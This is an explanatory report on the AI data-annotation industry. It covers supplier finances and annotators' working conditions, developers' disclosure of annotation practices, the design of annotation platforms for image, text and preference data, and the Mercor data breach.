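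Reusing a rubric lowers its cost per answer. A task that takes an expert four hours at $100 an hour costs $400. If a model uses the resulting rubric to grade 1,000 answers during training, the expert's work costs 40 cents per answer, plus the cost of running the grader. One WebGPT-style comparison by three people costs $22.50 and covers two answers. This helps explain why developers will pay for hours of a specialist's time, provided the rubric remains reliable over that much use.

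### The companies that supply annotators

A developer typically tells a supplier what data it needs, and the supplier recruits contractors, manages the project and delivers the results. The best-known suppliers are Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Handshake AI. Investors valued Surge at $25 billion in 2025 and Turing at $2.2 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for just under half of Scale AI, which gave Meta's competitors a reason to look for other suppliers.

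The most detailed financial figures are for Mercor, which started as a recruitment company in 2023. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

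Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the contractors' wages. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A customer therefore pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar of wages, and the $4 million of expert work in the table would cost about $6 million.

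A separate figure roughly agrees with this. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year, or three-quarters of the $2 billion in annualised revenue that 茄子 gives for June. The share was probably closer to two-thirds by August, when The Star published its figure, because revenue was growing quickly.

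Mercor has kept growing since. The research company Sacra estimates that its annualised gross revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Foody also claims a network of more than five million experts. The Star reports 30,000 contractors at work, less than 1% of that number, so most of the network seems to be waiting for a project.

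Depending on a few customers is risky for Mercor. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Mercor, which is raising money, has forecast to investors that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large businesses. It also forecasts a gross margin of 56%, which would require paying contractors a much smaller share of its revenue.

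One way to do that is to sell products that need less human labour per use. Mercor has bought Deeptune, which recreates business software for agents to practise in. Mercor's chief executive had backed the start-up, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to attract Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

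### Pay and working conditions

Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor's website listed an average of $86 an hour in January. However, $4 million a day divided among 30,000 people is about $930 each per week, or about 11 hours of work at $86 an hour, so the typical contractor must work part-time or earn less than the advertised average. Fortune reports that some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more.

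The 凤凰网 feature follows Katya (a pseudonym, because she feared retaliation), a former journalist who had lost marketing work to AI. After an AI interview, Mercor offered her a place on a project if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

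Katya liked the work and thought it paid well. Two days after she started, the project was put on hold, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening. She signed, had an introductory video call 45 minutes later, and worked until she could no longer stay awake.

Other accounts suggest that Katya's experience was not unusual, though none measures how common it is. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports complaints from Mercor contractors about intrusive surveillance. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, covers low wages, unpaid training, waiting for work, suddenly losing access to work and a lack of mental health protections. It also reports that workers value the flexibility.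 Because its publishers campaign for better conditions, the report is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They allege that Scale's Outlier platform tracks workers extensively through third parties, requires invasive biometric checks and ignores requests for access to personal data. In *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, a partly machine-written analysis, Hetzscholdt (2026) considers the evidence of tracking and unanswered requests compelling, but says the allegations of unlawful biometric processing and discrimination need further investigation.

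Some of the material is disturbing. The television writer had to generate images of decapitated women and sexual scenes to test whether models would refuse. Somebody has to look for such failures before the public finds them, but a project can warn annotators first, let them decline and limit how long they spend on this work.

The worst-paid work has often gone to poorer countries. TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. Their employer, Sama, replied that the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid also had to cover supervisors, benefits and other costs. Mercor, by contrast, says that 80% of its contractors live in the United States.

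Foody writes that Mercor has created "a new category of work" in which experts earn money from their unique knowledge, and Fortune lists remote work and freely chosen hours among the benefits. These advantages attract many contractors, but they do not resolve the complaints about monitoring or projects that end without warning.

Conditions can be much better. Most WebGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's surveys said they enjoyed the task and received fair pay, although a significant minority found it repetitive. But OpenAI surveyed only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so the results exclude anyone who disliked the work and left early.

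### How conditions affect the data

Paying by the item rewards speed. At 50 cents per comparison, an annotator who spends ten minutes checking sources earns $3 an hour, and one who glances at the answers for a minute earns $30. The hurried annotator will notice length and tone but miss a false date. OpenAI paid WebGPT's annotators by the hour, which removed this incentive. But hourly pay can encourage slow work, and a supplier may respond with monitoring software or a time limit.

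A strict time limit has much the same effect as a piece rate. Annotators who hurry when drawing bounding boxes leave gaps that a reviewer can spot in seconds, but a reviewer cannot tell from the file whether a preference judgement was hurried.

Projects that stop and start also lose experienced annotators. Annotators who have spent weeks on a project know how its guidelines apply to unusual cases, and their replacements have to learn this from scratch. If a supplier replaces the whole team between two batches, the labelling standard may shift even though the written guidelines stay the same. Developers can detect this by having both teams label some of the same items.

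Keeping the client secret prevents annotators from favouring its model. But if they also don't know what the product is for, they have to guess what makes a good answer, since a schoolchild and an accountant need different ones. A supplier could withhold the client's name and still describe the intended users.

Fear of losing access to work can distort labels. Annotators who don't know how the supplier measures quality, and have seen colleagues disappear from the project, have good reason to choose the label they expect the reviewer to choose. Agreement then rises, which looks like an improvement, but the labels contain less independent judgement.

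Little direct evidence exists on the size of these effects. A supplier could measure some of them by randomly assigning annotators to hourly pay or piece rates and comparing their accuracy on hidden gold items, or by checking whether accuracy falls late in a long shift. Monitoring also has some benefit, because records of copying and pasting help catch people who submit a chatbot's answers as their own.

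### What developers disclose

Chalkidis graded the public documents for six families of models on ten questions, including how the developers hired, selected and trained annotators. The best information comes from 2022 and 2023:

| Models | What the developer published about its annotators |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 people; roughly half Southeast Asian, 17% American; 75% under 35; about 90% with a degree |
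| Anthropic's early assistant (2022) | All in the US; 68% white; about 80% aged 45 or younger; over 70% with a degree |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Selection tests, but no number of people or demographics |
| First Gemini (2023) | General statements about diversity and responsible sourcing |
| Claude 3 and 4 | The kinds of task, and the fact that outside platforms manage the workers |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, Llama 3 and 4, Gemma, Qwen | Nothing about hiring, selection or training |

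People outside the companies can at least look into whose preferences the early models learned, but they can't do this for the later ones. Xu and colleagues also write that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, but they rely on Chalkidis, so this is not independent confirmation.

Commercial secrecy is an obvious reason for developers to disclose little about annotation, but Chalkidis thinks other factors matter more: reports now focus on new capabilities, the methods of collecting human feedback may have changed little, and models generate much of the data. None of these would prevent a developer from stating how many people worked on a model and where they lived. Chalkidis argues that omitting this information hides the labour the models depend on, including work that journalists have traced to poorer countries.

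The main voluntary standard is the guidance on responsible sourcing from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large developers. It recommends paying at least a local living wage, testing the instructions in a pilot and giving workers a way to raise problems. Google said its practices for Gemini's data build on this guidance, but did not publish the wages or contracts that outsiders would need to check this.

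In the EU, the GDPR gives annotators the right to see the personal data a platform holds about them, and some of the complaints against Scale AI concern this right. The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers about automated monitoring and to have a person review decisions such as closing an account. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but not to disclose who annotated that content or what the annotators earned.

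## Can one annotation platform serve images, text and language-model data?

One platform can store all three kinds of data, assign the work and export the results. Building one screen that suits both tracing an image mask and comparing two long answers is much harder, and quality rules written for bounding boxes can damage preference data without anyone noticing. An organisation that needs all three will usually do best to share records and accounts across tasks but choose the labelling screen for each task separately.

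### The layers of a platform

An annotation platform has at least eight functions, and an organisation can share some of them across images, text and language-model data without sharing the rest.

| Layer | Can one design serve all three? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and versions | Yes | Every item and label needs an identity and a history, though video takes up far more space |
| Task definition | Mostly | A settings file can describe classes, spans and comparisons, but a rubric also has to run |
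| Display and input | Rarely | Drawing needs zoom and precise clicks, while comparing answers needs room to read |
| Assignment | Mostly | A queue works for any item that exists before the annotator starts |
| Quality checks | The calculations, but not the rules | Low agreement means different things for a box and a preference |
| Model assistance | The connection, but not the models | One model outlines objects, and another drafts or judges text |
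| Staff and payment | Accounts and payment, but not recruitment | A doctor and a crowd worker need different tests, contracts and rates |
| Export to training | Yes, with a converter for each format | An image detector and a reward model read different files |

Storage is the easiest layer to share. Recording which version of the guidelines the annotator followed for each label also saves work later. If a team changes its rules partway through, as Volkov and colleagues did for ImageNet, it can find the affected labels in one search, whether they are classes, boxes or preferences.

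General-purpose platforms define each task in a settings file, so a new project doesn't need a new program. Label Studio, an open-source platform with a paid edition, uses templates that place images, text and questions on the screen. In Potato, an open-source platform that began at the University of Michigan, the settings file can also control how the platform assigns items and which models may help the annotators. An administrator can change a sentiment task into a comparison of two answers by editing that file.

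The staff layer should be easy to replace. Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years a standard source of crowd workers, closed on 30 September 2026, and Potato now keeps its Mechanical Turk connection only for archived studies. Potato also connects to other sources of participants, such as Prolific, and lets teams invite experts by link. A laboratory that had built its whole platform around Mechanical Turk accounts would have had to replace much more than its way of recruiting workers.

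### Three labels in one schema

A schema is the list of fields that every record must contain. The cyclist, the company name and the wine stain from earlier examples all fit the same one (the details are invented):

| Field | Box | Marked name | Preference comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Image 0417 | Sentence 2210 | Answer pair 0088 |
| Annotator | P07 | P12 | P31 |
| Guideline version | Street boxes 3.1 | Names 2.0 | Chat preferences 5.2 |
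| Value | Cyclist; left 412, top 230, width 80, height 160 | Organisation; characters 0 to 19 | A is better |
| Time | 2 December, 10:14:07 | 2 December, 10:15:31 | 2 December, 10:22:50 |

Only the annotation's value takes a different form for images, text and language-model data. The platform can store the value as a small piece of structured text and check each type with separate code, since a box must lie inside the image and a name must lie inside the sentence. Search, backups and progress reports can work without interpreting the value.

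The preference record is still useless on its own, because "A is better" means nothing to someone who cannot see A. It needs six more pieces of information:

| Information | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper? | With the item |
| Both outputs | The full text of answers A and B | With the item |
| Models that produced them | Version 14 for A and version 15 for B, with their settings | With the item |
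| Display order | B on the left, A on the right | With the annotation |
| Strength | "Much better" | With the annotation |
| Reason | "Bleach would ruin the wool" | With the annotation |

If three people judge a pair of answers, the platform stores one item and three annotations. It has to keep the full text of both answers because running the models again would probably produce different words. Recording the model versions helps a team find outdated comparisons or check whether an AI judge favours its own answers.

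Losing the order in which answers were displayed can make a dataset's labels useless. Suppose the platform shuffles the answers and records only that the annotator clicked "left". If someone later reads "left" as "A", the label will be backwards for the half of the pairs in which A was on the right. For an annotator who picks the better answer 84% of the time, the labels would then be right 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 50% of the time, no better than guessing. If every annotator had seen a given pair in the same order, their agreement would still look normal, so the usual checks would miss the fault.

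Training software needs a different file format for each kind of record. COCO's format stores the cyclist's box unchanged, as 412, 230, 80, 160. The format for YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, stores the box's centre and size as fractions of the image, which gives 0.235, 0.287, 0.042 and 0.148 for a photograph of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The company name becomes a B tag and an I tag. The comparison becomes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The file usually omits the display order, the reason for the choice and the annotator.

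The platform should keep the full records, because a team can produce all these files from them but cannot rebuild them from the files. Potato exports to 72 formats and imports from 41. Import matters for any organisation that uses several tools, because it may need to return labels to the tool they came from for correction.

### Work that strains the schema

The schema requires an item to exist before anyone labels it, so it does not fit tasks in which annotators chat with a model and compare its answers as they arrive. The annotator types a question, the model returns two answers, and the conversation continues from whichever one the annotator prefers. A second annotator would not have the same conversation, so the platform cannot simply send each item to three people.

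The platform can save the finished question-and-answer pair as an ordinary item and show it later to other annotators, who will judge the same text without having asked the question themselves. The platform also needs a live connection to the model, and annotators have nothing to do when that connection fails.

Edited text causes a different problem, because the annotator's label is also a new item. Potato lets annotators edit an agent's run and turns the result into demonstrations or into pairs for DPO. Each new text needs a link to the one it came from. Otherwise, a team might put an original answer in the test set and its edited version in the training data, and so test the model on text close to what it was trained on. If a prompt turns out to contain somebody's address, the links also help the team find the texts derived from it, which may contain the address too.

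The platform should also record how much of an edited text a person wrote. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for labelling the steps of an agent's run, which stores whether a person or a model gave each answer. If an annotator edits a model's suggestion, the tool counts the answer as the annotator's. This rule is reasonable for a label chosen from a short list, but it would count the model's writing as human work if an annotator changed one word of a long answer. A platform for demonstrations should therefore store the model's draft as well as the final version.

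A rubric is even harder to store as an ordinary label, because a grading model has to apply it. Revising a weight can change an answer's score, as the heavier penalty for bleach did in the wine-stain example. The platform therefore needs to store each score with the versions of the rubric and grading model that produced it, so that users can tell which scores came from the old rubric. The expert writing the rubric also needs to test drafts on sample answers, and a screen for that is more like a programmer's testing tools than a labelling form.

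When an agent works in live software, its actions can change the conditions for the next attempt. In the boiler task, the agent archived an email by mistake, so a second run would start with a different mailbox unless the platform restored the original. The record should therefore identify the saved state of the mailbox as well as the agent's version. Potato's *Release Notes* for version 2.4.0 describe a screen on which annotators watch an agent and judge it in real time, and another that records a person's clicks, typing and scrolling on live web pages. A second annotator can review a run from a recording alone, but restarting the agent from its third step also requires a copy of the software and data as they were at that moment.

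Even when a run is finished, annotators must decide what counts as one step. Huang and colleagues describe a run in which one agent passed parts of a question to two others. The final answer was correct, so a label for the whole run would be "success". But the steps included eight wasted rounds of searching, and one worker agent reasoned that a man was a software engineer, then confirmed that he was an actor.

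One block of text can contain several of these rounds of thinking, searching and answering. If one annotator labels the block and another labels each round, the platform has no matching labels to compare. Annotrace splits such blocks into rounds and does not ask for a separate label on the block. On 40 runs, it found exactly the 235 units that an earlier project had identified with a hand-built method, so the earlier project's labels still match the new records.

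### What general-purpose platforms can do

Potato is the best evidence that one platform can at least offer interfaces for annotating images, text and language-model data. *Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026) lists 39 types of annotation task for text, audio, images and video, as well as support for labelling agents' recorded or live work. By October, Potato's documentation listed 80 annotation schemas. Label Studio also covers text, images, audio and video, and its templates include pairwise comparisons.

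CVAT, the leading open-source tool for computer vision, takes the opposite approach. Potato's developers compare the three on a page based on the other products' documentation:

| Task or feature | CVAT | Label Studio | Potato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, polygons and masks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video tracks with filled-in frames | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 3D boxes in laser scans | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
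| Classes and names in text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise comparisons | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement between annotators | Yes, without correction for chance | Paid edition only, without correction for chance | Yes, with correction for chance |

The platform's developers are not neutral, but they concede that CVAT is better for large projects that involve only images and video. CVAT has more thorough tools for dividing work into jobs, supports a wider range of vision formats and has a very large community. CVAT's own comparison recommends it for large image, video and lidar projects, and lists server maintenance and complexity for beginners as drawbacks.

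A "yes" in such a table means that a feature exists, not that people work quickly with it or produce good labels. Pei, Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues (2022) tested the first version of POTATO on two annotation tasks and found that features such as keyboard shortcuts and highlighted keywords seemed to speed up labelling, especially for long documents and complex tasks. This is evidence that screen design matters, but it is little help in judging whether a general platform can match CVAT for masks.

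Potato's developers also report a per-frame overlap of 0.974 to 0.979 when their platform propagates a mask through a video. The SAM 2 model does the propagation, so the figure mostly measures that model's performance. CVAT can also use models for this task.

A team could compare CVAT and Potato directly and fairly cheaply by having the same annotators outline the same few hundred objects in both, with half the annotators starting in each tool. The team would then compare the times and how closely the outlines overlap with gold masks. If CVAT, the specialist tool, saved three seconds a mask, it would save about 8 hours on 10,000 masks, which hardly justifies maintaining a second platform. On the 4.3 million masks that annotators corrected in the first stage of Segment Anything, it would save about 3,600 hours, or $36,000 at $10 an hour.

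Three seconds is only 0.5% of a ten-minute comparison. A good comparison screen needs to help people notice a false date or a dangerous instruction, so speed alone would be a poor measure of its quality.

Supporting more kinds of data also requires more testing, because each additional kind of screen has to be checked. In version 2.4.0, Potato's developers fixed a mismatch between the original text of a dialogue and the text on the screen. Some of the annotators' highlights had failed to register, with no warning. The developers also fixed a bug that stopped the platform from correctly restoring earlier answers when annotators moved between items. Teams that share a platform share its bugs, even those that affect only one kind of task, so a team labelling dialogues could lose work to a bug that teams drawing boxes would never see.

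Even the layers that are easiest to share in principle may cost extra, as with Label Studio. According to Potato's developers, Label Studio's free edition has no agreement scores, review process or way to assign tasks, and its updates have contained only security fixes since March 2026. A small team can use it to label images, text and language-model data, but must handle quality checks and task assignment elsewhere or pay for a higher edition.

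### Why many teams keep separate tools

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built two labelling tools for its data platform. He, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OpenDataLab*, describe LabelU, which has more than 15 tools for images, audio and video, and LabelLLM, which annotators use to classify conversations and rank a model's answers. In their view, existing tools did not meet both needs because CVAT did not support text and the tool behind OpenAssistant handled only text.

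The same platform uses one language to describe every kind of dataset. The laboratory has converted more than 100 well-known datasets to it, and He and colleagues show how a developer can combine two of them, Pascal VOC and COCO, to train one object detector. They estimate that OpenDataLab can make data preparation 30% more efficient, but that estimate covers the whole platform and does not show whether two labelling tools are better than one. Still, their design supports using separate labelling screens with shared records.

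Converting datasets to a shared format does not reconcile their labelling guidelines. In some datasets, such as D²-City, a bicycle and its rider have separate boxes, while in others a single box covers both. Software can convert both kinds without an error message, but a detector trained on the combined data will learn from contradictory examples. Someone still has to read the guidelines and decide which labels to merge.

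Researchers most often build their own tools when they annotate agent runs. The OSReward team, for example, made a custom website to replay its runs. Huang and colleagues complain that every study of why agents fail "builds its own throwaway tool", because monitoring software records runs but lacks proper labelling features, and ordinary annotation tools don't represent steps or tool calls. Their criticism covers Label Studio, doccano and INCEpTION, but not Potato, which can convert runs from 15 formats, including several that Annotrace reads, and lets annotators rate each of an agent's actions. Annotrace therefore fills a narrower gap than its description suggests, though it may still handle nested steps better for systems with several agents.

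There is no strong evidence that either tool produces better labels. Huang and colleagues had two models label six runs with Annotrace, and the models agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%). This shows that the tool can collect and compare labels, but not that people would label more accurately with it than with a spreadsheet and a screen recording.

Companies that supply annotators have another reason to keep their own systems, since they use the same software to recruit people, track their hours and pay them. Scale AI's annotators, for instance, work on its Outlier platform. A developer that buys data from several suppliers will therefore get it from several platforms, whatever tool it prefers, and has more control over the format of the records than over the interface annotators use.

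### Rules that do not transfer

A platform can calculate agreement for boxes, names and preferences with much the same code. Krippendorff's alpha needs only a measure of how far apart two labels are, which can be based on the overlap of two boxes or the difference between two ratings. Problems arise when the platform uses the agreement score to decide which annotators' work to trust.

Imagine ten annotators who compare 100 pairs of equally accurate answers. Six always prefer the shorter answer and four always prefer the longer one. A dashboard ranks them by how often they agree with their colleagues:

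| | Prefer short answers | Prefer long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 4 |
| Colleagues who make the same choice | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agreement on the dashboard | 56% | 33% |

If the manager removes everyone below 50%, average agreement rises from 47% to 100%. This looks like a great improvement on the dashboard, but the data no longer shows that some people like long answers. The same ranking would be useful for boxes, because an annotator whose outlines overlap poorly with everyone else's has probably been careless or misread the guidelines.

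Removing the four annotators might still be correct if the developer had decided that its chatbot should be brief. That depends on whether the annotators' role, in Coyne's terms, is to extend the designers' judgement, to give evidence or to exercise authority. The type of label does not show which role applies, because annotators see the same question, "Which answer is better?", in every case. Whoever defines the task therefore has to choose the quality rule along with the question, and needs the option of not ranking annotators.

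Entrance tests have a less obvious version of the same problem, because one test can be strict for image classes and weak for comparisons. In an example from Potato's guide to agent runs, annotators train on five items and the pass mark is 80%, so they must get at least four right. Someone guessing between two answers in a comparison would pass 19% of the time, while someone guessing among ten image classes would pass about once in 2,200 attempts.

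Time limits also need separate settings. Most competent annotators take about seven seconds to draw a box, so an alert for any label that takes less than ten seconds would flag them. The same alert would miss an annotator who spends one minute on a comparison that requires ten minutes of checking sources. For comparisons, the limit could depend on the length of the answers.

A dashboard can also be misleading when a batch is unanimous. If everyone labels 50 harmless comments "acceptable", the observed and expected disagreement are both zero, so alpha is undefined. Displaying it as 0 would wrongly flag good work as a problem. Potato instead displays an explanation of why there is no score.

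Some checks work for all three kinds of data. Potato can hide a model's suggestions from annotators on a random share of items and compare the labels on those items with labels made with the suggestions visible. This can reveal whether people are copying the suggestions, both when they choose a class for a photograph and when they pick the better of two answers. The team would still have to decide how much the suggestions may influence labels, and should accept much less influence when it wants people's own preferences.

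### The breach at Mercor

A shared platform also puts more confidential material in one place. For street photographs, the main concern is usually the privacy of the people in them. Data for language models can also reveal what a developer is working on, since its prompts and rubrics describe what the next model should be able to do. Writing for Scale AI in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) says that training data carries the priorities of the laboratories that commissioned it. The point is sound, although Scale has a commercial interest in making it because it sells itself as a trustworthy supplier.

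On 24 March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting software to AI services, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Their code was meant to steal login credentials. About a week later, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

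Outsiders do not know exactly what the attackers took. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that the group claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reports as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data.

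Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026). By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits alleging that the breach exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims, which it calls speculative.

The screenshots matter for the design of a platform, whether or not the allegations are true. A supplier may take them to check that people are working and store them with its staff records, but they can also show the customer's prompt and an unreleased model's answers. Strict protection for the dataset does little good if the staff records contain images of the same data.

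Using separate labelling tools would not by itself have prevented such a breach, because two tools can rely on the same library. Another attack came through LiteLLM in October. Its developers had accidentally published a key in May and removed the file, but never cancelled the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). An attacker used the key to distribute a malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours.

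A company that brings the work in-house no longer depends on a supplier, but its data can still be exposed. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that in June Meta paused a programme that recorded its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training, after sensitive data had been left exposed.

An organisation can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each project its own storage and keys. Annotators should see only the items assigned to them, and the platform should delete screenshots as soon as reviewers no longer need them. Potato, CVAT and the free edition of Label Studio can run on an organisation's own servers. This keeps the data away from the tool's vendor, but the organisation has to install security updates itself, which a small team may forget to do.

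### Choosing a platform

A small laboratory should normally use one existing tool. If it labels only images and video, CVAT is the obvious choice. For text, comparisons or a mixture, Potato offers more free quality checks than Label Studio. Before the laboratory commits to a tool, two people should label about 50 items, and the team should export the results and load them into its training program. This will show whether the export contains everything the training needs while the task is still easy to change. A laboratory should build its own interface only if its items don't fit an existing one, as may happen with agents that delegate work to each other.

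A company that needs all three kinds of data has more to gain from a common system, but it should start by standardizing its records. Every tool should use the same identifiers for items and annotators, attach a guideline version to each label and send its results to the same storage. The company can then use CVAT for image masks and a general platform for text and comparisons, and replace either tool without losing its annotation history. Each task should keep its own quality rules, even if all the managers use the same dashboard.

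Whether to build a specialised screen depends on the cost of the annotators' time as well as the number of items. Suppose a better screen for writing rubrics costs $20,000 and saves a specialist 15 minutes on a four-hour task. At $100 an hour, it saves $25 a task and pays for itself after 800 tasks. A mask tool that costs the same and saves three seconds a mask at $10 an hour pays for itself after 2.4 million masks. Specialised screens are common in computer vision because the volumes are so large, but expert work can justify one with far fewer items.

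A frontier developer will probably have to accept several platforms, because its suppliers bring their own. It can still use its contracts to require every supplier to record the same fields, including display order, the guideline version and any AI tools the annotator used. It should also send some identical items to every supplier to check whether they use the preference scale the same way. NVIDIA's two vendors may not have done so.

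Such a developer should keep its unreleased models, its practice environments for agents and the master copy of its rubrics on its own systems. Suppliers' annotators can reach a model through a connection the developer can close at once. The developer also needs its own up-to-date copy of the guidelines, gold items and finished labels, so that if it has to suspend a supplier, as Meta did, another can take over.
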